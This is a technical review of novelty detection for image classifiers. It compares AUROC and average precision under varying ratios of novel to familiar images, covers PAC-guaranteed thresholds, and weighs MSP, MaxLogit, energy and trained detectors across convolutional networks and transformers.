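The ratio of familiar to novel images does not change the AUROC on average, because the AUROC compares one random novel image with one random familiar one. Ahmed and Courville correctly call it insensitive to skew, and decline to use it for that reason. Bahat and Shakhnarovich, however, write that the AUROC depends on the ratio of incorrect to correct classifications, and that comparisons between detectors should therefore keep that ratio constant.

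However, the ratio seldom changes alone. Bahat and Shakhnarovich wrote about detecting a classifier's errors. A more accurate classifier makes fewer errors, and the remaining ones may be harder or easier to detect. The AUROC can then change along with the ratio, but it changes because the images are different.

Their test with novel classes has a similar complication, because they count misclassified familiar images as images to reject. Suppose the AUROC against correctly classified images is 0.70 for novel images and 0.80 for misclassified ones (invented numbers). With 20 novel and 34 misclassified images, the combined AUROC is 0.76. With 60 novel images, it falls to 0.74, even though neither separate AUROC has changed. Their advice to keep the test set constant is sound, but the reason they give is not true of AUROC in general.

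Small groups also make the AUROC noisy. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.009 with 1,000 novel and 9,000 familiar images. Reducing the familiar images to 1,000 to balance the test raises the error only to 0.010. With 10 novel and 990 familiar images, the error is about 0.08, so differences between detectors will often be due to chance.

The ratio of familiar to novel images affects the AUROC if the detector learns from the test images. Ochal and colleagues compared ordinary detectors with *transductive* ones, which adjust to the whole unlabelled batch of test images before scoring it. They used batches of 150 images, first with equal numbers of familiar and novel images, then with varying ratios.

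| Detector | Adjusts to the test batch? | AUROC, equal | AUROC, varied | AUPR, equal | AUPR, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | No | 76.2 | 76.2 | 76.1 | 72.0 |
| MSP of a simple classifier (SimpleShot) | No | 70.6 | 70.5 | 69.9 | 65.7 |
| OSTIM | Yes | 83.8 | 82.0 | 84.0 | 75.0 |
| EOL | Yes | 87.2 | 84.5 | 86.8 | 76.6 |

For the two ordinary detectors, the AUROC barely changes while the AUPR falls by about four points. OSTIM and EOL also lose AUROC, because they score the same image differently when the ratio changes. In a separate experiment at fixed ratios, EOL's AUROC was 78 with 20% novel images and 90 with 80%. Its AUPR rose from 48 to 97, but most of that rise would occur for any detector. A threshold or a fixed logistic detector on the logits scores each image separately, so the ratio doesn't affect an image's score.

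### Equal halves or rare novelty?

Shafaei and colleagues test every detector on equal numbers of familiar and novel images and report accuracy. They aim to measure how well a detector separates the two groups without information about how common each is. A detector that relies on novel images being rare can't beat guessing in this test. They leave it to the detector's users to account for how common novel images actually are and how much each kind of error matters.

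Ahmed and Courville assume that novel images are rare and important to catch. They consider precision more relevant than the false positive rate and report only average precision. They add that the AUROC is optimistic when familiar images greatly outnumber novel ones. In a simulated example with few positive cases in *Metrics reloaded*, the AUROC is 0.95 and the average precision is 0.32.

The 0.95 is correct as a statement about ranking, so calling it "optimistic" is a little unfair. It misleads only readers who take it to mean that most flags are right. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) rejects several of the usual arguments for preferring the area under the precision-recall curve. It finds no basis for the claim that this measure focuses on the rare class. The areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves are both weighted averages over the false positive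 rate, and the precision-recall version puts more weight on thresholds at which the detector flags few images.

Two imaginary detectors show how much this weighting matters. Detector A ranks half of the novel images above every familiar image and the other half below all of them. Detector B ranks every novel image below the top 10% of familiar images but above the rest. With a large test set, the results are:

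| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Average precision, half novel | 71% | 76% |
| Average precision, one in ten novel | 54% | 33% |

A's AUROC is no better than guessing. But A is better for a biologist who has time to check only a few photographs, because everything at the top of its list is novel. B is better for someone who must find nearly all the novel images and can tolerate many false alarms. Average precision is higher for B in the balanced test and for A in the unbalanced one. *Benchmark of Data Preprocessing Methods for Imbalanced Classification* warns of such reversals when the ratio in a dataset differs from the ratio in the real problem.

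This weakens the case for average precision at the test set's own prevalence. The 10% prevalence in the CIFAR-10 test comes from the number of classes, and it is no more realistic than 50% unless it matches the application. A test can serve both purposes if it reports the true and false positive rates across thresholds. Readers can then put their own prevalence into the formula for precision and average the results. The AUROC remains useful for comparing tests with different ratios.

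Unfamiliar images can also outnumber familiar ones. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), by Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, is a set of three medical benchmarks covering tissue samples, keyhole surgery and brain scans. The familiar test sets are small because medical data are scarce. The average set of unfamiliar or shifted images is 24 times as large as the familiar set for tissue, 59 times for surgery and 3.3 times for brain scans. At the surgery ratio, a detector that guesses at random has an average precision of about 98% when unfamiliar images are the positive class. Gutbrod and colleagues point out that hospitals instead see mostly familiar images and an occasional unfamiliar one.

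They therefore compute the area under the precision-recall curve twice, once with each group as the positive class, and report the harmonic mean, which is low if either value is low. This stops a useless detector from getting a high score, but the result still depends on the ratio. Random guessing would get about 8% at the tissue ratio, 3% at the surgery ratio and 36% at the brain-scan ratio, compared with 50% for equal halves. Their main measure, the AUROC, doesn't depend on the ratio.

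Weighting the images to match the prevalence of novel images in a hospital would help, but it can't make up for the small number of familiar ones. The surgery benchmark has 427 familiar test images, so a false alarm rate of 1% corresponds to about four false alarms. When novel images are rare, precision depends heavily on this rate, and thousands of extra novel images don't help estimate it more accurately.

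### Thresholds that use prevalence

A threshold set from familiar images alone can't guarantee how many novel images the detector catches. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) show in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* that a guarantee is possible if you also have an unlabelled sample of both familiar and novel images, such as ordinary field photographs, and know the prevalence p of novel images in that sample, or an upper bound on it.

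For a threshold τ, let F₀ be the share of familiar images with novelty scores of at most τ, Fₙ the same share for novel images, and Fₘ the share for the mixed sample. The mixed sample combines the two groups, so

Fₘ = (1 − p)F₀ + pFₙ

We can measure F₀ on familiar images and Fₘ on the mixed sample, then solve for the unknown:

Fₙ = (Fₘ − (1 − p)F₀) / p

Fₙ is the share of novel images that the detector misses at this threshold, and we can estimate it without labelling any novel images. Suppose p is 10%, and 80% of the familiar images and 73% of the mixed sample score at or below τ. Then Fₙ = (0.73 − 0.72)/0.1 = 0.10, so the detector misses 10% of novel images. The method uses the highest threshold whose estimated miss rate is within the target, which keeps false alarms as low as the target allows.

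Dividing by p magnifies any sampling error. If the 73% in the example were really 73.5%, the miss rate would be 15% instead of 10%. Liu and colleagues prove that the method misses at most a share q + ε of novel images, with probability at least 1 − δ, if both samples contain more than

n = ½ · ln(2/(1 − √(1 − δ))) · (1/ε)² · ((2 − p)/p)²

images. Here q is the miss rate the method aims for and ε is an allowance for sampling error. Take 5% for q, ε and δ, so that the detector catches at least 90% of novel images with 95% confidence. Each sample then needs about 7,900 images if half of the mixed sample is novel, 315,000 if a tenth is, and 35 million if a hundredth is.

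In practice, far fewer images than the formula requires may be enough. In simulations that aimed to catch 98% of novel points, the average detection rate was 97.5% with samples of 10,000 points, 10% of them novel. The formula would have required about 860,000 points to guarantee the detection rates achieved with these samples. But the average was only 71% with samples of 100 points at 1% prevalence, which contain about one novel point each.

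The guarantee holds for any novelty score, but a poor score will cause many false alarms. Liu and colleagues tried the method with the MSP of a classifier trained on 200 ImageNet classes, treating 800 others as novel. It caught close to the intended 95% of novel images. A longer version of the work, *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022), reports that the false alarm rate in this test was high because the score didn't separate the many novel classes well from the familiar ones.

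Using an upper bound instead of the true prevalence is safe as long as novel images don't tend to score lower than familiar ones, but it can cause many more false alarms. In the example above, assuming a prevalence of 20% instead of 10% would raise the estimated miss rate from 10% to 45%, so the method would need a much lower threshold. In the 2022 experiments, overstating the prevalence by at most one percentage point raised the detection rate by up to 4.7 points and the false alarm rate by up to 24.6 points.

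Estimating the prevalence from the unlabelled sample is difficult even with unlimited data. If a tenth of the sample is novel, the scores could be the same as if a fifth were novel and half of those novel images scored exactly like familiar ones. Many estimators therefore estimate the smallest prevalence that fits the data. This may be below the true value, in which case the guarantee no longer applies. Liu and colleagues tested nine estimators and found that several gave usable results. An expert could also label a random part of the sample to get an upper bound on the prevalence.

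The guarantee still holds if the proportion of novel images changes after the threshold is set. One can therefore set the threshold on a sample with unusually many novel images, which makes the estimate more precise, and use it where such images are rarer. But the novel images in use must come from the same distribution as those in the sample. If a new species that more closely resembles a listed one arrives in the stream next year, the detector may miss far more of its specimens than the guarantee allows.

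## Which threshold score detects novel classes best?

The best score depends on the classifier. On convolutional networks, which most of the early experiments used, MaxLogit usually detects withheld classes slightly better than the MSP. On some recent transformer classifiers, the MSP does better than MaxLogit, and energy does worst. Training the classifier better or choosing different novel classes usually affects detection more than changing the score does.

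### MaxLogit on large datasets

Until 2019, researchers had mostly compared detectors on small images with at most 100 classes. In *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019) tested six detectors and three ways of training the classifier on ImageNet and a 434-class scene dataset. ODIN worked best. Special training methods helped less than on small datasets, and were not much better than ordinary training when the novel classes came from the same dataset as the training classes.

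They did not test MaxLogit, which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed the same year for classifiers with many similar classes. Hendrycks and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, on ImageNet's thousand classes and again on Places365, which contains photographs of 365 kinds of scene. The table gives averages over several sets of unfamiliar images. The last two columns show the share of familiar images that the detector wrongly flags at the threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

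| Training data | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, MaxLogit | False alarms at 95% detection, MSP | False alarms at 95% detection, MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.852 | 0.872 | 41% | 36% |
| Places365 | 0.760 | 0.858 | 53% | 37% |

On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.901 with the MSP and 0.902 with MaxLogit. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that small datasets had hidden MaxLogit's advantage.

However, these averages include random noise and textures, so the experiment is much stronger evidence about detecting those than about detecting novel classes. More than half of the gain on Places365 comes from computer-generated blobs, where the AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.98. The test closest to novel class detection used photographs of kinds of scenes that Places365 lacks. There the AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64, and the false alarm rate at 95% detection rose from 88% to 89%.

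MaxLogit has a clearer advantage when an image can have several labels. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a multi-label classifier on MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, and tested it on 20 classes missing from its training data. MaxLogit had an AUROC of 0.903. Using the MSP instead, which applies a softmax to the logits, lowered the AUROC by 19.6%.

### Withheld classes and random splits

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) compared the scores in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, using classes withheld from the same dataset. They randomly split each of three small datasets into familiar and novel classes five times. For ImageNet, they treated the usual thousand classes as familiar and tested on two sets of a thousand other classes, one easy and one hard. The ± figures are standard deviations over the five splits.

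| Dataset | Familiar / novel classes | MSP | MaxLogit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 / 4 | 0.878 ± 0.026 | 0.883 ± 0.035 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 / 10 | 0.726 ± 0.034 | 0.757 ± 0.033 | 0.031 |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | 6 / 4 | 0.784 ± 0.030 | 0.814 ± 0.029 | 0.030 |
| ImageNet, easy | 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.785 | 0.818 | 0.033 |
| ImageNet, hard | 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.718 | 0.732 | 0.013 |

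MaxLogit is ahead in every row, but its lead on the small datasets is never much more than one standard deviation, and on CIFAR-10 it is far less. If one paper tested the MSP and another tested MaxLogit, each on its own random split of CIFAR-100, the MSP could easily come out ahead.

The table reports only means and standard deviations, but we would need the difference between the two scores on each split to work out how certain the gaps are. A split with hard novel classes should lower both scores, so the gap may vary much less than either score. If we ignore this and treat the two columns as independent, the CIFAR-100 gap has a standard error of about 0.02 and is about one and a half standard errors wide.

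Each ImageNet figure comes from a single classifier. The test sets are large enough that the choice of images adds little error, but a different training run or a different set of a thousand novel classes might change the gap.

The table doesn't include the plain energy score. The closest score Dietterich and Guyer tested is DICE, which sets 90% of the weights that produce the logits to zero and then uses the softmax denominator, whose logarithm gives the energy. DICE did worse than MaxLogit on the three small datasets and about as well on ImageNet.

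### Better training or a better score?

Vaze and colleagues had already recommended MaxLogit for novel classes, but their experiments show that the choice of score matters less than the classifier's training. They used six standard tests. In the tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), the classifier trains on six of the ten classes, and the other four are withheld as novel. In CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, it trains on four CIFAR-10 classes, and the novel classes are 10 or 50 classes from CIFAR-100. In the last test, it trains on 20 classes of TinyImageNet, and the other 180 are novel.

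Many papers had compared their methods with 2018 MSP results from networks trained for only 30 epochs. Vaze and colleagues trained the same small network for 600 epochs, augmented the training images more strongly, and changed the learning rate more gradually. The table gives the mean AUROC over five splits.

| Test | MSP, 2018 training | MSP, better training | MaxLogit, better training |
|---|---|---|---|
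| MNIST | 0.978 | 0.986 | 0.993 |
| SVHN | 0.886 | 0.960 | 0.971 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 0.901 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR+10 | 0.816 | 0.956 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR+50 | 0.805 | 0.940 | 0.965 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.577 | 0.827 | 0.830 |

Better training raised the MSP's AUROC by 0.139 on average. Switching to MaxLogit added another 0.017. The gain from MaxLogit was almost nothing on TinyImageNet and 0.035 on CIFAR-10, which is seven times what Dietterich and Guyer found with a different network and splits. So neither study gives a reliable figure for how much MaxLogit helps on a given dataset.

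This also changed the comparison with more complicated methods. One of the strongest, ARPL+CS, learns a point for each class that represents everything outside that class, and generates artificial images to confuse the classifier. Once Vaze and colleagues gave it the same improved training, its average AUROC was within 0.001 of MaxLogit's. Much of the earlier improvement over the MSP apparently came from comparing well-trained networks with a poorly trained one.

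MaxLogit doesn't outperform the MSP on every measure. On TinyImageNet with only 100 epochs of training, MaxLogit had a higher AUROC (0.696 versus 0.689) but scored lower (0.507 versus 0.514) on a combined measure that counts a familiar image as a success only if the detector accepts it *and* the classifier names it correctly. The MSP can do better on the combined measure because it also tends to be low when the classifier confuses two familiar classes.

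### Easy and hard novel classes

Random splits leave the difficulty of the novel classes to chance, so Vaze and colleagues created the Semantic Shift Benchmark to control it. For ImageNet, they used the tree that organizes its labels, in which an elephant is a kind of mammal, and measured the distance between two classes by the length of the path between them. They added up each candidate novel class's distances to all thousand familiar classes, then took a thousand candidates with small totals as the hard set and a thousand with large totals as the easy set.

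A class with a small total distance is close to the familiar classes on average, but it may not closely resemble any one of them. Distance in a tree of labels also only roughly reflects how similar things look.

The benchmark's other three datasets contain birds, cars and aircraft, with difficulty based on visible attributes. The bird photographs, for example, have labels for 312 attributes such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast, and a novel species counts as hard if it shares many of these with a familiar species. Vaze and colleagues avoided the usual ImageNet pretraining for these three datasets because ImageNet contains some of the same classes. They started instead from a network trained without labels on photographs of places.

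MaxLogit's results were:

| Dataset | Familiar classes | Accuracy on familiar classes | AUROC, easy | AUROC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 100 | 86.2% | 0.883 | 0.793 |
| Aircraft | 50 | – | 0.907 | 0.823 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 78.8% | 0.787 | 0.728 |

The bird and aircraft figures for hard classes include some classes of medium difficulty. Moving from easy to hard classes lowers the AUROC by 0.06 to 0.09, which is more than MaxLogit gained over the MSP in any test by Dietterich and Guyer or by Vaze and colleagues. The number of novel classes has a much smaller effect. When Vaze and colleagues tested on 10,000 random ImageNet classes instead of 1,000, the AUROC fell by only about 0.006.

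MaxLogit's advantage also seems to shrink as the novel classes get closer to the familiar ones. In Dietterich and Guyer's results on the same two ImageNet sets, the advantage was 0.033 for the easy classes and 0.013 for the hard ones.

### Does accuracy predict detection?

Vaze and colleagues argue that the better a classifier tells its familiar classes apart, the better it detects novel ones. Across their small tests, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95. This figure alone is weak evidence because it combines different datasets. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and easy to tell from novel digits, while TinyImageNet is hard in both respects. The correlation would be high even if making a classifier more accurate on a single dataset did not improve detection.

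Comparisons within one dataset are more informative. Vaze and colleagues improved the training on TinyImageNet in steps and measured the effect with MaxLogit:

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 passes | 64.3% | 0.696 |
| 200 passes, smoother learning-rate schedule | 77.7% | 0.748 |
| The same, with stronger changes to the images | 79.8% | 0.766 |
| 600 passes | 82.5% | 0.782 |
| Adding warm-up and label smoothing | 84.2% | 0.830 |
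| Combining five networks | 85.3% | 0.840 |

Accuracy and AUROC rise together, with a correlation of 0.93, but not at a constant rate. The first improvement added 13.4 percentage points of accuracy and 0.052 of AUROC. Warm-up (starting with a low learning rate) and label smoothing (training towards a probability below 100% for the correct class) together added only 1.7 points of accuracy but nearly as much AUROC, 0.048. So accuracy can't be the only thing that affects detection.

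On ImageNet, the correlation across different types of network was 0.88 for the hard classes and 0.63 for the easy ones. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99 for both. A vision transformer did not fit the trend, but its pretraining had included the "novel" classes.

Vaze and colleagues explain the link through calibration. When a calibrated classifier gives a probability of 70%, it is right 70% of the time. With unlimited data, ordinary training would produce such a classifier, so they expect more accurate classifiers to be better calibrated and their low probabilities to be more meaningful. The argument is incomplete because calibration concerns only images of familiar classes. A classifier could be perfectly calibrated on cats and dogs and still give every fox a 99% probability of being a dog.

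Earlier studies had found accuracy to be a poor guide to detection. In Ahmed and Courville's experiments on withheld CIFAR-10 classes, two changes to the training raised accuracy, but only one of them, which raised it slightly, also improved detection. Shafaei and colleagues, who tested on unfamiliar images from other datasets, also concluded that accuracy was not enough to predict detection.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. The classifiers in the TinyImageNet experiment had accuracies from 64% to 85%, while those that Ahmed and Courville compared were all between 96% and 97%. Within such a narrow range, other effects of a training method can easily outweigh the effect of accuracy. Vaze and colleagues note that their trend becomes less clear at very high accuracy. A detector can also reject many images from other datasets by their style alone, which further complicates the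 comparison.

Even within the ResNet family, the link is probably weaker than a correlation of 0.99 suggests. Dietterich and Guyer used ResNet-34, which is smaller than the benchmark table's ResNet-50. With the same threshold score and the same easy ImageNet classes, ResNet-34 had an AUROC of 0.818, against 0.787 for ResNet-50. It was also slightly ahead on the hard classes, at 0.732 against 0.728. Larger ResNets are normally more accurate, so differences in training are the most likely explanation.

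*A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026) provides some support for the link in video. It compares two systems that learn each action from a few clips, and the one that classified familiar actions as well or better was also consistently better at detecting new ones. With only two systems, other differences between them could explain the result.

### Large-scale tests since 2024

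Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, divided ImageNet's classes in three ways, from easy to hard. Each division has familiar classes, "negative" classes that a classifier may train on as examples outside the familiar classes, and unknown classes that appear only in the test. They combined three training methods with five detectors, including MSP and MaxLogit. Most combinations detected new images from the negative classes well but images from the unknown classes poorly, especially in the harder divisions, and no choice of score fixed this.

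van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, returned to these divisions. They trained every network from scratch, so that none had seen the unknown classes in pretraining. Their main measure is the area under a curve that combines correct classification with the rejection of unknown images. On CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, MaxLogit improved it by up to 2.2 percentage points over the MSP. On ImageNet, scores that depend on the overall size of the features, as MaxLogit does, consistently did better than the others if the classifier had trained only on familiar classes.

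That order can change if the classifier also trains on negative classes. Some training methods, such as outlier exposure, push the features of negative images towards zero. When the negative classes resemble familiar ones, the features of those familiar classes shrink too. A score that depends on feature size can then do worse than the MSP. This problem barely appears on CIFAR, where the negative classes look quite different from the familiar ones. Van den Bergh and colleagues therefore warn that small tests with negative classes do not predict results at a larger scale.

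### Transformers reverse the order

OpenOOD is a widely used benchmark that treats ImageNet's thousand classes as familiar. Its "near" images come from the hard ImageNet set of Vaze and colleagues and from NINCO, which was designed to avoid overlap with ImageNet's labels. Its "far" images show plants, textures and assorted objects. *Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports results for ResNet-50 and two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. The last column gives the share of familiar images that each score wrongly flags as novel when the threshold catches 95% of near images.

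| Classifier | Score | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | False alarms at 95% detection, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | MSP | 0.760 | 0.852 | 66% |
| | MaxLogit | 0.765 | 0.896 | 68% |
| | Energy | 0.759 | 0.895 | 69% |
| Swin-T | MSP | 0.768 | 0.863 | 71% |
| | MaxLogit | 0.757 | 0.848 | 81% |
| | Energy | 0.732 | 0.813 | 83% |
| ViT-B/16 | MSP | 0.735 | 0.860 | 82% |
| | MaxLogit | 0.683 | 0.835 | 92% |
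| | Energy | 0.624 | 0.790 | 93% |

On ResNet-50, MaxLogit still beats the MSP, by 0.044 on far images but by less than 0.005 on near ones. This continues the pattern from the easy and hard ImageNet classes. With thresholds that catch 95% of near images, the MSP causes slightly fewer false alarms than MaxLogit.

On both transformers, the MSP detects novel classes best and energy worst, for both near and far images. The gaps on ViT-B/16 are larger than almost any that favored MaxLogit in the earlier tests of novel classes. On ViT-B/16, a MaxLogit threshold that catches 95% of near images also flags about 92% of familiar ones, compared with 95% for a random score.

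Other papers report nearly the same numbers. *Sparsity as a Key* (2026) reports Swin-T's results separately for the two near sets. The MSP's AUROC is 0.718 on the hard ImageNet classes, compared with 0.683 for energy, and 0.817 on NINCO, compared with 0.784, so its lead doesn't depend on one unusual set. For MaxLogit on ResNet-50, Liang, Hou and colleagues found 0.725 and 0.804, and the mean of the two matches Shin and Kim's figure. Because the papers share a benchmark and probably the same trained networks, their agreement shows that the calculations are repeatable but not that other transformers would behave the same way.

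The way the transformers in OpenOOD were trained could matter more than their design. When van den Bergh and colleagues trained a transformer, Swin-B, from scratch on one of their ImageNet divisions, the methods compared much as they had on ResNet-50.

These results also bear on the dispute over whether more accurate classifiers detect novel classes better, because the answer may depend on the score. *Sparsity as a Key* reports that Swin-T classifies 81.6% of ImageNet's test images correctly, while the ResNet-50 that Vaze and colleagues tested reached 78.8%. If the ResNet-50 in OpenOOD is no more accurate than theirs, Swin-T is the more accurate classifier, and it is slightly better at detecting near images with the MSP but slightly worse with MaxLogit.

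Shin and Kim also tested GEN, which measures how widely the probabilities are spread over the classes. Like the MSP, it needs only the softmax output. Its AUROC on near images was 0.769 on ResNet-50, 0.790 on Swin-T and 0.763 on ViT-B/16, higher than all three simpler scores on each classifier. The best of the 18 detectors they compared, most of which also use the network's features, reached only about 0.80. A better score can therefore recover much of the performance lost on a transformer, but near novel classes remain hard to detect.

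### Networks pretrained on larger collections

The order is even less predictable for networks pretrained on large collections of web images. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares classifiers built on two such networks, CLIP and DINOv2. ImageNet is again the familiar dataset, and the unfamiliar images come from four others. In the classifier with 79.4% accuracy, the mean AUROC is 0.882 for energy and MaxLogit and 0.820 for the MSP. In the one with 86.0% accuracy, the MSP leads with 0.873, followed by MaxLogit with 0.847 and energy with 0.821. Changing the network can therefore reverse the order on the same images, although these cross-dataset tests are weak evidence of how well any of the scores detects a new class.

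MaxLogit has a much larger advantage in a model that matches images to written class names. *ΔEnergy* (2025) tests such a model on four splits of ImageNet's own classes:

| Score | Split 1 | Split 2 | Split 3 | Split 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.779 | 0.687 | 0.791 | 0.824 | 0.770 |
| MaxLogit | 0.999 | 0.981 | 0.910 | 0.994 | 0.971 |
| Energy | 0.999 | 0.982 | 0.907 | 0.994 | 0.970 |

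MaxLogit beats the MSP on every split, and the mean gap of 0.20 is several times the largest that Dietterich and Guyer or Vaze and colleagues found. This result is not a good guide to ordinary classifiers, because the logits here measure how well a picture matches a phrase, and the model has very likely seen the supposedly novel classes in pretraining.

### Choosing a score

For a convolutional network trained only on the familiar classes, MaxLogit is a reasonable default and should raise AUROC by between zero and about 0.035 over the MSP. For an ImageNet transformer like those in OpenOOD, the MSP is safer than MaxLogit, and GEN is worth trying. Energy has no clear advantage over MaxLogit in any of the novel-class tests, and it is clearly worse on the transformers.

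Testing the scores on the classifier in question is better still. They all use the same logits, so once images from some withheld classes have been run through the classifier, comparing another score takes almost no computation. The classes used to choose the score should differ from those used to report its performance, for the same reason as with the settings of a trained detector. The comparison should also cover several withheld classes, because a 0.01 difference in performance on one could easily reverse on another.

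## Do trained detectors beat a simple threshold?

Detectors trained on a classifier's logits have not clearly beaten a simple threshold at finding novel classes. In the most relevant experiment, a small neural network on the sorted logits had an AUROC of 0.716, and the maximum softmax probability (MSP) had 0.715. Trained detectors have done much better when they used more than a single image's logits, or when they learned from novel examples similar to those in the test.

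### Changing the outliers after fitting

*Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018) introduces the OD-test, which measures whether a detector fitted to one kind of outlier also detects others. Each trial uses three datasets. For example, a classifier is trained on CIFAR-10, a detector is trained to separate other CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, and the detector is then tested on separating further CIFAR-10 images from pictures of clothing. The detector's training and test sets each contain equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

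A simple threshold is set by the same steps. The MSP cutoff is chosen to work best on the house numbers, and it may be wrong for clothing.

Shafaei and colleagues used each of six datasets in turn as the familiar one. They drew outliers from the other datasets, a set of printed letters and two kinds of random noise, and removed any classes that two datasets shared. Four of the familiar datasets had eight usable outlier sets and the other two had seven, so an ordinary test with two datasets has 4 × 8 + 2 × 7 = 46 possible pairs. Using a different outlier set for the final test gives 4 × 8 × 7 + 2 × 7 × 6 = 308 combinations.

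A further experiment shows why the third dataset matters. Large image networks were trained to separate familiar images from outliers directly from the pixels. They were almost perfect on the two datasets they had trained on, but their average accuracy on the third was 68%. If they still accepted nearly all the familiar images, they flagged only about 36% of the new outliers, since the average of 100 and 36 is 68.

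### The SVMs in the OD-test

Two of the detectors in the OD-test are SVMs on logits. One of them, LogisticSVM, has a misleading name. Shafaei, Little and Schmidt's code repository, *OD test*, describes it as an SVM on the logits of a network trained with a k-way logistic loss, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. "Logistic" therefore refers to the classifier's training, so we can't learn from the OD-test whether logistic regression makes a better detector than an SVM.

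The SVM detected novel classes more accurately from the logits of ordinary classifiers, a method Shafaei and colleagues call ScoreSVM, than from the logits of classifiers trained with separate yes-or-no questions. This was true for both network designs they tried, even though a classifier trained with yes-or-no questions can answer "no" to all of them.

ScoreSVM also did better than two methods that average predictions, one from seven runs of the same network with random parts switched off and the other from five separately trained networks. But Shafaei and colleagues don't claim that it beat a threshold on the MSP. On the datasets with larger images, the most accurate detector was ODIN, which thresholds the MSP after changing the temperature and slightly shifting the pixels. Even so, its average accuracy stayed below 80%. ODIN has three numbers to choose, while a linear SVM on the 200 logits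 of a TinyImageNet classifier has 201. But ODIN also uses the classifier's response to the shifted pixels, which the original logits don't contain, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a simpler rule.

The OD-test is better evidence about the effect of changing the outliers than about detecting novel classes, because its outliers are noise or come from other datasets, and some are very easy to tell apart from familiar images. A threshold on the pixel-space distance to the nearest training image, without a classifier, was more accurate than the MSP on average, although it did little better than guessing on the larger images.

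### Avoiding unfamiliar examples altogether

Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, argue that a detector shouldn't have any settings that depend on unfamiliar examples. They replace each logit wₖ·z with the cosine of the angle between the weights and the features,

cos θₖ = wₖ·z / (‖wₖ‖‖z‖)

and flag an image if its largest cosine is below a threshold. The network has to train with this new output layer, which lowered the accuracy of their larger CIFAR-100 classifier from 81.0% to 78.5%. They suggest keeping a standard network for naming the class if that loss matters.

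Techapanurak and colleagues ran a version of the OD-test with more outlier datasets and AUROC instead of accuracy. They compared their cosine method with the MSP, ODIN and a detector that uses logistic regression to combine distances measured in several layers of the network. They report that their method won by a large margin, but claim only that it was at least comparable when the other detectors were tuned on examples from the test's own outlier dataset. This suggests that the more adjustable detectors had done well earlier partly because they were tuned on the right examples. However, the cosine method also changes the classifier, so its lead doesn't show how a trained detector and a threshold would compare on the same logits.

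They also noticed that the cropped TinyImageNet and LSUN images in many published tests have a black frame two pixels wide. A flexible detector fitted to one of these sets could succeed on the other by responding to the frame. Testing on a different outlier dataset therefore doesn't always expose overfitting.

### The test with withheld classes

Bahat and Shakhnarovich test the question more directly on STL-10, since their novel and known classes come from the same dataset. They withheld ten different pairs of classes in turn, so each class was novel twice. Each time, they fitted the neural detector with stand-ins from the other eight classes. The table gives the AUROC.

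| Novel classes | MSP | Neural detector on sorted logits | The same, with transformed copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane, bird | 0.732 | 0.734 | 0.774 |
| Car, cat | 0.717 | 0.724 | 0.780 |
| Deer, dog | 0.718 | 0.722 | 0.772 |
| Horse, monkey | 0.724 | 0.722 | 0.769 |
| Ship, truck | 0.655 | 0.637 | 0.691 |
| Airplane, dog | 0.724 | 0.730 | 0.768 |
| Cat, horse | 0.725 | 0.723 | 0.776 |
| Deer, ship | 0.706 | 0.709 | 0.762 |
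| Car, monkey | 0.708 | 0.712 | 0.749 |
| Bird, truck | 0.737 | 0.746 | 0.782 |
| **Mean** | **0.715** | **0.716** | **0.762** |

Given only the sorted logits, the neural detector beats the MSP on seven pairs, by at most 0.009. The mean difference of 0.001 is smaller than its standard error, which is about 0.002 if we treat the pairs as independent.

The largest difference is on ships and trucks, where the detector does worse by 0.018. When these are the novel classes, six of the eight stand-in classes are animals, so the detector is trained mostly on animals as novel examples and then tested on vehicles. Overfitting to the stand-ins would produce this result, but one pair is weak evidence of overfitting, and the MSP also does worst on this pair.

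Adding the logits of the five transformed copies helps on every pair, by 0.036 to 0.063 over the MSP. It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from detecting novel classes. With classifiers that were only 57% accurate on average, well over half of the images to flag were misclassified familiar ones. In a separate STL-10 experiment without novel images, the copies and the neural detector together raised the AUROC for detecting misclassified images from 0.806 to 0.846. A similar gain on the misclassified images alone would account for much of the improvement in the table.

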